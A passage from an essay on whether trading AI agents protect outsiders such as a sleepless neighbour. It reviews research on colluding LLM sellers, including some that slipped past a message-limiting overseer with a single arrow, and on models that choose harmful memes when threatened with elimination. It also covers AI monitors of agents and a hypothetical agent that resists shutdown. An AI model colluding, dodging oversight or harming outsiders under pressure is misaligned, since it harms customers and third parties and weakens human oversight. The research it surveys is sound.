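In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five AI buyers and five AI sellers in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In each round, the buyers made bids, the sellers set asking prices, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

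Most of the sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers varied whether sellers could message one another, whether an overseer watched those messages, and whether a chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't keep their profit margins healthy.

| Conditions for the sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages | $90.52 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 |
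| Messages and the chief executive's threat | $96.26 |
| Messages, an overseer and the threat | $96.16 |

Letting sellers talk raised their asking prices, but buyers still paid only about the competitive price on average. The chief executive's threat had a much larger effect. Under it, the price was $96.26, so a buyer gained $3.74 on each lot instead of $10. The overseer, which could cut sellers' messages to five characters, lowered prices when there was no threat but made almost no difference when there was one. Some sellers got around the limit by sending a single arrow to suggest a price cut.

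High prices didn't raise the sellers' total profit, which averaged about $451 when they could send messages and $613 when they couldn't, although the results varied so much that the gap may be due to chance. A likely reason is that buyers refused to pay and fewer trades took place. C, who is kept awake by the parties, can't make them less profitable in this way because she isn't buying anything.

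Agrawal and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers. Prices averaged $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude sellers. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sellers that couldn't send messages. The agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. In each round, they set prices and saw how much they sold. Two agents told to care about long-run profit settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level, while two that cared only about immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price. As with A and B, patience sustained cooperation, but here it did so at the customers' expense.

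The arrangement broke down easily when the sellers differed in patience or information. Prices were only 10 percent above the competitive level when one seller was patient and the other impatient, and 7 percent above it when one knew less about past prices than the other. Adding a fourth and fifth seller also helped customers. Three patient sellers charged 36 percent above the competitive level, but four charged 11 percent above it and five only 3 percent. A size difference between the two models had little effect, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed.

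Customers therefore gain from variety and competition among sellers, but a neighbour probably would not. In Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market, trading harmed the outsider more when more people could make each trade. If four landlords compete for party guests, the guests pay less, but C may hear more parties.

### Whether AI sellers punish cheating

High prices alone don't show that agents are keeping a bargain. Two sellers might both charge too much because each has misjudged the market. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) point out that a cartel holds together only if its members punish anyone who cheats.

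To tell these cases apart, Tran and Yu copy a simulated market while it is running and force one seller in the copy to cut its price. They then compare how the rival behaves in the copy and in the original. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the researchers force one down to 1.63. If the rival also drops to 1.63, the first seller gains little or nothing from the cut, and the threat of a matching cut may keep prices high. If the rival keeps charging 1.81, it is not enforcing the high price.

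Of nine models that set prices from instructions alone, without special training, only GPT-5.2 reliably punished a rival's price cut by lowering its own price more than a seller maximising immediate profit would. Even GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several models wrote about price wars but never started one.

Tran and Yu also trained small models by rewarding them for profit. One group trained against a rival that copied every price cut. When two agents from this group met, both charged high prices, but neither responded if the other cheated. Another group trained against a rival that often cheated, and learned to match its cuts. Pairs from this group enforced high prices in four of nine training runs. In the main examples, both kinds of pair earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so an observer looking only at prices or profits couldn't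 have told them apart.

Keppo and colleagues defend measuring prices instead of motives because a high price costs a customer the same whether it is accidental or enforced. But the cause matters for predicting what agents will do to anyone else. In the account of A and B, each keeps its word because the other would retaliate. Tran and Yu's results suggest that many current agents instead follow habits, such as charging twice their cost. If so, better incentives between agents may do less than the theory predicts to make them trustworthy partners or to sustain harmful arrangements.

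### Other cases without an outsider

In Project Deal, Anthropic's trial of haggling agents, anyone who got a poor bargain was using the market. Tran and Yu mention other research in which agents share a resource and sometimes exhaust it, as households might overload a shared energy supply. Agents that take too much harm other users, and often themselves, so they have a selfish reason to agree on limits. They would lack that reason if the damage fell only on outsiders, such as a town downstream.

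AI agents have harmed a real outsider by cooperating, though not by trading. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation jointly attacked the company Hugging Face.

### Privacy and pollution in two-player games

A few experiments give AI agents a reason to think about people outside the deal. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) told models a moral story and then had them play two games in which the ethical choice cost them money. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and in the other, players decided how much to pay into a shared fund that benefited them both.

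In one story, two companies are developing rival AI models and can train them on data that violates users' privacy. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50 new users in a month. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, the scandal reduces the total from 100 to 60, and each gets 30. In another story, two makers of household cleaner can use a cheap formula that damages the environment. In the third, business partners have promised to report their earnings honestly.

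Nine models played against scripted opponents, some that always cooperated and some that never did. Averaged over all the stories, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1 15.3 percent. All of these models now have successors.

The privacy and pollution stories involve outsiders, since neither the companies' users nor a river can negotiate in the game. But Backmann and colleagues built the games so that the moral choice also benefits the other company. A model might therefore respect privacy to protect users or to cooperate with the other company. The averages also include the story about honest reporting, where the only possible victim is the partner. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would protect an outsider when doing so is against its partner's interests.

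C's situation is the reverse, because A and B both do better if they ignore her. A privacy story would match it only if the two companies shared the stolen data, both profited, and no scandal followed.

### Harmful memes

The victims in *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) are closer to C. Ten models played investors in a simulated online market for memes. In each round, a model read about a news event, picked a meme and a community to post it in, and earned "karma" based on how popular the post would be. Some of the memes were harmful by the researchers' definition, for instance because they contained slurs, mocked a disability or presented an invented claim about a public figure as fact. One suggested hanging the former British prime minister Boris Johnson.

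The people such memes attack are outsiders because they have no part in the market. But they lose nothing, because the researchers never posted the memes and didn't give the targets any karma to lose. The experiment tests whether agents will harm outsiders for gain. The agents were competing for attention rather than making deals with one another, so it doesn't test whether trust between trading partners makes such harm more or less likely.

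Every model chose harmful memes more often when told it had to reach a target to survive in the simulation, with an average increase of about 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent, and Gemma3-12B's rose from 79 to 90 percent.

Sakib and colleagues also asked models, outside the market, whether each of 92 memes was harmful. The models classified 81 as harmful. Under pressure in the market, they identified harm in only 49 of the same memes.

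That drop doesn't show that the market stops models from recognising a harmful meme. In the first test the researchers asked directly about harm, while in the market the model was explaining an investment and had to raise the subject itself. The researchers also measured acknowledgement by searching for 30 words, including "edgy", "dark", "risk" and "removed". An explanation that mentioned only the risk of the post being removed would have counted as acknowledging harm, while one that described the harm in other words would not. The results do show that models can often recognise a harmful meme and choose it anyway.

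In a more controlled test, the researchers gave three models the same 33 news events and changed one part of the instructions at a time. Telling the models to pursue karma aggressively didn't make them choose harmful memes more often, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. Adding a rule that agents below the target would be eliminated raised the rate from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, even when the rule was worded calmly.

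The threat of elimination therefore increased the harm, but the chance to earn more did not by itself. The chief executive's threat in Agrawal and colleagues' auction had a similar effect. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary commerce, but less so about firms that replace any agent whose earnings fall short.

A simulated moderator removed 30 percent of harmful posts and imposed a penalty. On average, the best harmful meme for an event had an expected payoff of about 2,850 karma, compared with about 5,430 for the best funny one, so an agent that calculated correctly would have avoided harmful memes out of self-interest. When the researchers raised the chance of removal to 50 percent, the models under pressure still chose harmful memes about as often as before.

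Corrective charges might not protect C, because agents like those in MemeEconomy might go on holding parties at a loss. C would then need an outright ban or a better agent.

The researchers also report that agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent of the time after a round with no removal. This difference isn't good evidence that punishment backfires, because the models that often choose harmful memes also have the most posts removed, so they account for more of the choices made after a removal.

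In a final variation, three models advised a client on what to post instead of investing for themselves. They mentioned harm or risk more often, but they also recommended harmful memes more often, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The comparison covered only 33 events for each model, and most of the increase came from Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that buys or sells for a user is probably more like this adviser than like an investor whose own survival is at stake.

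### Trained concern and incentives

Suppose A turns down a party because of the woman downstairs. A may expect to lose business if it accepts, or it may be acting on a concern for strangers that it learned in training. Developers try to make their models harmless as well as helpful, so an agent may bring that concern into a market that doesn't encourage it.

Backmann and colleagues' results fit this second explanation. All nine models cooperated less when they played the same kinds of games without a moral story. GPT-4o cooperated 20.1 percent of the time without a story and 68.1 percent with one, while Qwen-3-235B went from 0 percent without a story to 7.9 percent with one. An agent that cared only about its payoff would have no reason to treat the two versions differently. The models may have learned real concern for users and rivers, or only which answer people approve of, but in either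 case the change came from what they had learned and not from what their partners could do to them.

The human experiments support the same conclusion. Students in Zurich refused money for the sake of a patient they would never meet, and no trading partner rewarded them for it. If an AI agent did the same, the patient would benefit, but the refusal wouldn't be evidence that trade gives agents a reason to protect outsiders.

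An experiment could separate the two explanations by combining Bartling and colleagues' design with the example of A, B and C. Two agents would decide whether to make a profitable booking. In half the games, the booking would take 10 points from a neighbour, and in the other half there would be no neighbour. Some pairs would meet only once, while others would expect to deal with each other many times. The neighbour would have her own score but no way to speak, pay or retaliate.

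If the agents turned down more bookings when there was a neighbour, they would show concern for her. If they did so equally often in single and repeated games, that concern wouldn't depend on their relationship with each other. To support the hopeful view of agent markets, agents that expect to meet again would have to protect her more than agents that don't, and the theory gives no reason to expect this.

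Researchers could then add more landlords, so that each agent knew another would accept the booking if it refused. In Amsterdam, this made people act as though they didn't care about the vaccines, even though they still thought the trades were wrong. Agents trained to care about outsiders might resist this effect better than people, or they might have learned from human writing the same excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

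Repeating the test after training the agents further for profit would also be useful. In Tran and Yu's experiments, such training changed how small models treated their rivals, and the result depended on which rivals they had met. A firm that trained its booking agents only on deals between landlords and guests might weaken their concern for neighbours without meaning to. Its tests wouldn't reveal this if they measured only how well the agents served landlords and guests.

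## Who upholds protection for people who cannot pay for it

Every protection described so far needs an enforcer. An official has to collect the noise charge, a court has to uphold C's right to quiet, and trustees have to guard the money for people born in 2090. Even Krier, who would leave most conflicts to bargaining, relies on the state to enforce the bargains. C can't reward an honest official or punish a corrupt one, so the official needs some other reason to act for her.

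### Why there is no political Coase theorem

Coase's reasoning seems to apply to governments as well as neighbours. If a policy does more harm than good, the people it harms could pay the ruler to change it, and everyone would be better off. Bad policies should then be rare, whoever is in power.

The economist Daron Acemoglu explained what is wrong with this argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). A court can enforce a deal between Coase's farmer and rancher, but nobody can hold a ruler to his side of a bargain, because he controls the courts and the police.

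Suppose a mayor with complete power over the town allows the parties because the agents' owners pay him 3 points a week. C inherits some money and offers him 5 to stop them. If she pays in advance, he can keep the money and let the parties go on. She could ask him to give up control of the police first and promise him a pension in return, but once he has no power, he can't make her pay it. Both would gain from a deal, but neither can guarantee to keep their side of it.

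A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this account. Groups did better when their members had more ways to bind themselves to a promise. This was true even when some players could bind themselves more than others, and even when players had to redistribute political power to use these options. But an experimenter can make a promise binding by writing it into the rules of the game, and a real ruler's subjects have no such outside party to enforce the ruler's promises.

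Acemoglu's argument explains why even people who can pay for protection may not get it. Without her inheritance, C faces the same problem and also has very little money.

### What states have needed from their citizens

The mayor may still keep a promise if he needs the townspeople next week. Suppose their work, taxes and willing obedience are worth v points a week to him, and they would withdraw all of it for good if he broke his promise to ban the parties. By keeping the ban he gets v every week. By breaking it he gets v once more, before people react, and 3 a week from the agents' owners from then on. Keeping the ban is at least as good for him when

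v/(1 − δ) ≥ v + 3/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δv ≥ 3. If v is 6, he keeps his promise as long as his δ is at least 1/2. If v is 4, he needs a δ of 3/4. If v falls below 3, no amount of patience is enough.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, in these terms, AI could reduce v almost to zero. They think that governments, like economies and cultures, have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they suggest that states built schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order or join a coup.

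The rulers of states that live on oil, which political scientists call "rentier states", don't depend much on taxing citizens. This can leave citizens with less say, and the rulers can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on the profits of AI systems to develop in a similar way.

Taxes could turn the mayor against C even if nobody bribed him. Suppose the town takes a quarter of whatever A and B earn. It collects 1.5 points in a week with parties and 0.5 in a week without, so enforcing the ban reduces its revenue by 1 point a week. That loss hardly matters while most revenue comes from people's wages, but it matters much more when most comes from agents.

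Automation could also weaken two checks on the use of force. A government has to avoid angering the people from whom it recruits its police and soldiers, and individual officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their families. Machines have no such ties, and with enough surveillance a government might stop a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, people may no longer understand those laws well enough to appeal to them.

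This forecast depends on AI taking over most of what people now do for the state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped while people still did half the work, v might stay high enough. Even a steady decline in v might do no visible harm at first. A mayor with a δ of 0.9 keeps the ban until v drops below about 3.3, so C could sleep well for years and then suddenly lose her protection.

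The argument also explains the protection of workers better than that of people who can't work. The penniless man in the seaside town never contributed much to v, yet many states house and feed people like him. Votes, relatives and ordinary decency must explain part of that. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this by counting voting as a separate check on the state. But many of the people who speak up for him are workers and taxpayers, and if they lose their influence over the state, he loses his most useful supporters.

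Redistribution, the obvious remedy for poverty, could make the state still harder to control. If the state taxes the owners of AI agents and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for food while it depends less and less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy then treats people well only if the state does. The household that needs 0.5 units of food a day might hesitate to protest against the mayor who provides it. Kulveit and colleagues still list taxes on AI revenue among their remedies, along with required human oversight of important decisions and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan, and they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable a forbidden activity is, the more people will try to get around the limits.

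### Elections after the need for workers has gone

One reply is that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. A retired voter's ballot counts as much as a worker's, and a mayor who loses an election has to leave office even if the voters paid little in taxes. Even if states first gave people the vote because they needed soldiers, they may not be able to take it back when they no longer need soldiers.

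Norway is an encouraging case. It was a democracy long before it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one while putting much of the revenue into a public fund. Perhaps oil mainly harms countries whose institutions are weak when they find it. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so oil has made the state only somewhat less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a much larger change.

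Elections also partly solve Acemoglu's problem. They divide power among judges, legislators, civil servants and police officers, so a mayor who wants to ignore a court needs many of them to cooperate. That protection depends on some of those officials refusing. If a single office commands AI systems that do all their jobs, it needs nobody's agreement. A legislature could require those systems to refuse orders that a court has found unlawful, but somebody would still control their retraining.

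Kulveit and colleagues think that elections could continue but decide less. Politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and voters would struggle to judge the results. They think more direct democracy might not help, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever AI systems persuade the public to want.

Even an election that works perfectly protects only people whom enough voters care about. Universal suffrage greatly helps the penniless man if many other voters are poor or fear becoming poor. But C may be outvoted 17 to 3 in her own street, and people born in 2090 have no vote.

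### Cheap auditing of officials

AI might also make officials easier to watch. A human auditor samples a few files a year, but an AI auditor could compare every noise complaint with every permit and every payment to the mayor's relatives.

As with the noise charge, a fine can be smaller when fewer offences go unnoticed. If auditors catch the mayor in nine weeks out of ten, a fine of about 3.3 points each time cancels out a weekly bribe of 3 points.

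The threat of a fine doesn't deter anyone if nobody will collect it, no matter how often auditors catch offenders. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes the same point about AI agents, that monitoring finds problems but doesn't punish anyone for them. Monitoring may still change behaviour when people dislike being exposed, or when voters act on what they learn. A mayor who fears losing an election has to worry about a published audit, so auditing strengthens a working democracy much more than one that has stopped working.

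The auditors need checking too. Kolt discusses using AI systems to monitor other AI agents, which may be the only way to keep up with their speed. But the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents, and people who trust them may look less carefully themselves. If the government owns the auditing system, it can also decide what the system looks for.

Auditing is also no use against harm that an official causes openly. If the council repeals the noise ban after a public debate, its records will be in order, but the noise will still keep C awake.

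### Owners who defend one another's property

A different reply relies on the self-interest of property owners. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that powerful AIs would have a reason to respect the law protecting human property, because they would use the same law to keep peace among themselves. If some AIs seized human property, the others would have to wonder whether theirs would be taken next.

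Suppose an AI owns property worth 1,000 points and would gain 10 points from joining such a seizure. If the seizure raised its chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, it would do better to refuse. The more the AI owns, the less risk it should accept for the same gain. This could protect people whose work is no longer useful, because the AI's reason to refuse depends on their owning property under the same rules as it does, not on what they can do.

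The calculation depends on how much one seizure raises the chance of others. A sharp distinction, like Carruthers's line between humans and animals, could remove AIs' fear that their own property would be seized next. "Only humans lose their property" is a very clear line, and AIs that could inspect one another's code might reassure each other that it would hold.

People can also be ruined without anyone stealing from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable. A woman with modest savings would use them up on necessities, but because nobody had seized her property, other owners would have no precedent to fear.

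The penniless man gets very little from this norm. If it covers people's bodies as well as their belongings, it gives him important protection against being killed or enslaved. But it won't feed him, and it may make it harder to feed him. Owners who fear any precedent for taking property may resist the land tax that kept everyone alive in Coles and Hammond's model, because a tax also takes property without the owner's consent.

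C does a little better if she owns her flat, because A can't simply take it. But owning it may not give her a right to quiet at night. The owners might not want property to include that right, since AIs don't sleep and have no use for it themselves.

The norm would do more for the poor if everybody owned something before they had to rely on the norm for protection. Voters who still have influence could demand that the government give each person a share in the companies that own the agents, and a trust could hold shares for later generations. The norm would then protect these shares as it protects everyone else's property. This seems to be the best use of the argument, but it depends on people granting the shares while they still have political power, and somebody would have to provide for anyone who later lost their share.

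### Legal duties to people outside the deal

All the replies so far depend on someone having a reason to protect C. Another approach is to make protecting her one of the agents' duties, so that A must consider her even if she has nothing to offer. A legal duty can forbid the harm however much the traders would pay, whereas a charge puts a price on it.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, seems a natural place for a duty to protect people who cannot pay. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that computer scientists have usually considered two parties, the agent and whoever sets its goal. Agency law adds a third party, the one the agent deals with on somebody's behalf. If an agent hides whom it works for, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. If the agent promises more than its user authorised, the third party can sue it for the loss.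 Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they represent, so that the third party knows who will pay.

"Third party" here mostly means the other side of the deal. When A acts for the landlord, the third party is B's client, and C is not part of the deal. Training A to be open with B would make their trade more reliable but would not help C.

Kolt discusses a problem closer to C's. He argues that researchers have concentrated on making one agent pursue one person's goals, and that this leaves out harm to everybody else. An agent that runs an online shop, for example, might do what its owner wants and buy goods whose production badly damages the environment. Kolt suggests that agents should serve a wider range of interests, and points out that the law already has rules for people who serve several others at once, such as trustees, who may have to treat all beneficiaries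 impartially.

A can't be a trustee for the whole town, though. It would owe the landlord a profitable letting and C a quiet night, and it couldn't provide both. A duty not to cause serious harm that A can foresee would be easier to apply. This duty resembles the constraint that Endörfer and Larue proposed for traders, except that courts would enforce it.

Such a duty could fit with loyalty to the user. Riedl and Desai think an AI agent should put its user first except where that would break the law. If the law forbade late parties above a bedroom, a loyal agent would refuse to help with one, just as it would refuse to forge a signature.

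Where the law doesn't require an agent to protect outsiders, its duty of loyalty to its user weighs against doing so. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $500. Two sellers offer the same model, and the agent picks the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end cruelty to animals. A human agent who did this without telling the user would breach the duty of loyalty. By the same reasoning, if A secretly gave up 2 points a week for C's sake, the landlord might have a claim against the company that trained A. The simplest solution is for A to tell the landlord beforehand that it won't book parties, so that he can accept this or choose another agent.

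Enforcing duties against AI agents is also difficult. Kolt notes that an agent doesn't by default care about money or freedom, so a court can't deter it with fines or prison. Developers could train it to care, but an agent that valued its own money might put that ahead of its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Courts therefore have to act against the people and companies behind the agent. Kolt warns that under ordinary agency law, a person's liability depends partly on how much control they have over whoever acts for them. An owner could therefore reduce his liability by leaving A unsupervised, unless the law held him responsible anyway.

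### Agents trained to care about outsiders

C would need a court less often if A were not inclined to harm her. Developers already train models to avoid some harms. Riedl and Desai describe two stages of this training. In the first, the model learns from examples of good responses. In the second, a program trained on judgments from humans or another AI model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most companies use this process to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

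"Harmless" has mainly covered the text a model produces, such as insults or bomb-making instructions. An agent that books flats can do harm without writing anything objectionable. To teach it about C, developers would need examples in which a polite, lawful and profitable booking keeps somebody awake, and a scoring program that marks the booking down.

Trained concern doesn't depend on C's power, and it works even when nobody is watching. It also doesn't need to be strong. In the earlier example, A stops cooperating with B once it gives C's loss a fifth as much weight as its own.

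Developers still have to decide how much weight each outsider should get. In *What Should AI Owe to Us?* (2022), which Kolt cites in support of agents that serve many roles and values, the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan proposed an approach called contractualist alignment. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known version of contractualism asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Unlike in Gauthier's bargain, a person's objection counts according to how good a reason it is, regardless of her bargaining power. Tan and colleagues later argued that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in them would agree to, instead of simply satisfying its user's preferences.

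A letting agent's role might include a rule about noise. C could reasonably reject a rule that allowed parties every weekend, because she would lose 10 points a week. The landlord could object to a ban, but he would lose only 2 points and could let the flat to quieter guests. A therefore refuses the party bookings. It would do the same if C had no money or did not know which agent made the bookings. If C were a heavy sleeper who lost almost nothing, the landlord would have the stronger objection.

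Good values in each agent may not be enough to prevent harm that comes from the combined actions of many agents. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco when three reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, prices rise to meet demand that doesn't exist, and hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty. Every system did what its designers specified. Phantom bookings are dishonest, so better values might have prevented this case. But thousands of honest delivery agents that each send one more van down a street would still harm the people who live there.

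Trivedi and colleagues would therefore test agents alongside other agents that adapt to them, and treat institutions as part of the design. For the vans, that might mean training each agent to follow a shared limit on traffic and to report when the limit isn't working. Somebody still has to set the limit, so training agents to care about others can reduce the need for a public authority but can't replace it.

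### Who chooses the values

If developers train agents to protect outsiders, a few companies may decide how millions of people trade. Developers might disagree about whether animal suffering counts as harm, for example. Kolt asks whether agents should serve their users, the companies that built them or some more abstract purpose, and leaves the question open.

Leaving everything to the user is also a choice of values, because it gives C's interests no weight unless the landlord cares about her. Developers can make their choice less controversial by focusing on serious harms that almost everybody recognises, such as illness and lost sleep. People can agree that an agent shouldn't cause these harms even if they disagree about other moral questions, such as eating meat.

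For harder cases, developers could ask the public. Kolt mentions Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to identify principles for training a language model. That gives people a say without requiring them to buy anything. Whether C has a say depends on who takes part, and someone would have to speak for future people. Trivedi and colleagues give a practical reason to include those affected: people resist or evade arrangements they consider illegitimate, and cooperation can then fail.

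### What a developer can't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that prices let people act on it anyway. A developer of AI agents also lacks this knowledge, such as which flats have thick walls, which neighbours work nights and which streets have residents who enjoy a party. If she trains every agent to refuse all noisy bookings, she will block many harmless ones.

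But prices don't carry this knowledge to A either, because nobody buys or sells C's sleep. If A considers only the price of the flat, it has less information about the harm than the developer does. The developer can also train A to find out, for instance by messaging the neighbours before accepting a large group. Krier hopes personal agents will do something close to this, except that A would ask because the answer matters, not because C might pay.

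Neighbours may exaggerate when they lose nothing by complaining, so A could check their answers against sound meter readings or other people's reports. A would still make mistakes, but ignoring everyone outside the deal is a mistake whenever the harm is serious.

### Competition from agents that serve only their users

If A turns down the parties, the landlord can replace it with an agent that accepts them. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure throughout the economy and in government, so that people who resist it lose their place to people who don't. They quote another paper's summary that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

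Some landlords will pay a little more for a considerate agent, and some developers may want a reputation for making one. The experiments in Amsterdam suggest that people easily abandon such restraint when they expect someone else to make the deal. A rule that covers every agent in the town works better. If all agents have to refuse late parties, a landlord gains nothing by switching agents, and the guests have nowhere else in town to go.

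The rule has to apply everywhere the competition takes place. A town can enforce quiet hours by itself because flats can't move away, but it can't do much about greenhouse gases because factories can move elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which give up some of the gains from AI to protect their people will fall behind countries that don't, so they think success depends on international coordination.

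Developers may have more influence than landlords because many different agents can run on the same underlying model. If a few widely used models all refuse to cause serious harm, a landlord who wants one that doesn't refuse has to look for a model without this training or try to talk a trained one out of it. Riedl and Desai note that the first option takes suitable hardware and skill, and that the second is getting harder. That would probably deter a landlord with 2 points a week at stake, but a company with thousands of flats could afford to try.

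### Developers' own interests

Developers also want to make money, and what they call ethics may serve that aim. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. If agents could also reject sellers on moral grounds, the company could excuse the purchase by claiming that the $425 seller treated its workers badly.

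The structure of these systems makes such steering easy. Riedl and Desai point to guidelines that OpenAI published in February 2025, under which a model follows the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds on it, then the user's. This order would let a platform protect C from a user who didn't care about her, but it would also let the platform sacrifice her interests to a landlord who paid it to.

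Disclosure would help to distinguish an agent's concern for others from self-dealing by the company that runs it. The company could publish the harms its agents consider, tell users when and why an agent passes over a cheaper offer, and refuse payments from sellers. Outsiders need a way to check that it does these things. Kolt discusses proposals to give external auditors more access to the models, including their code and training data, and to label agents' actions and keep records of them.

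Companies sometimes adopt protections before a law requires them, because doing so may help them in court. According to Riedl and Desai, eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a trust and safety programme with 4,000 staff, 70 of whom worked on counterfeits, and this helped it win when the jeweller Tiffany sued it over fake goods. Riedl and Desai think good training practices could protect AI companies similarly.

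Tiffany was not a party to the sales it complained about, just as C is not a party to the bookings. But it had trademarks, lawyers and enough money for a long case, so eBay had good reason to take it seriously. Developers will have the same reason to consider C if the law gives her a claim and someone will bring it for her, such as a public prosecutor, a charity or a lawyer who represents thousands of sleepless neighbours for a share of the damages. People born in 2090 can't hire a lawyer now, so a legislature would have to let somebody sue on their behalf.
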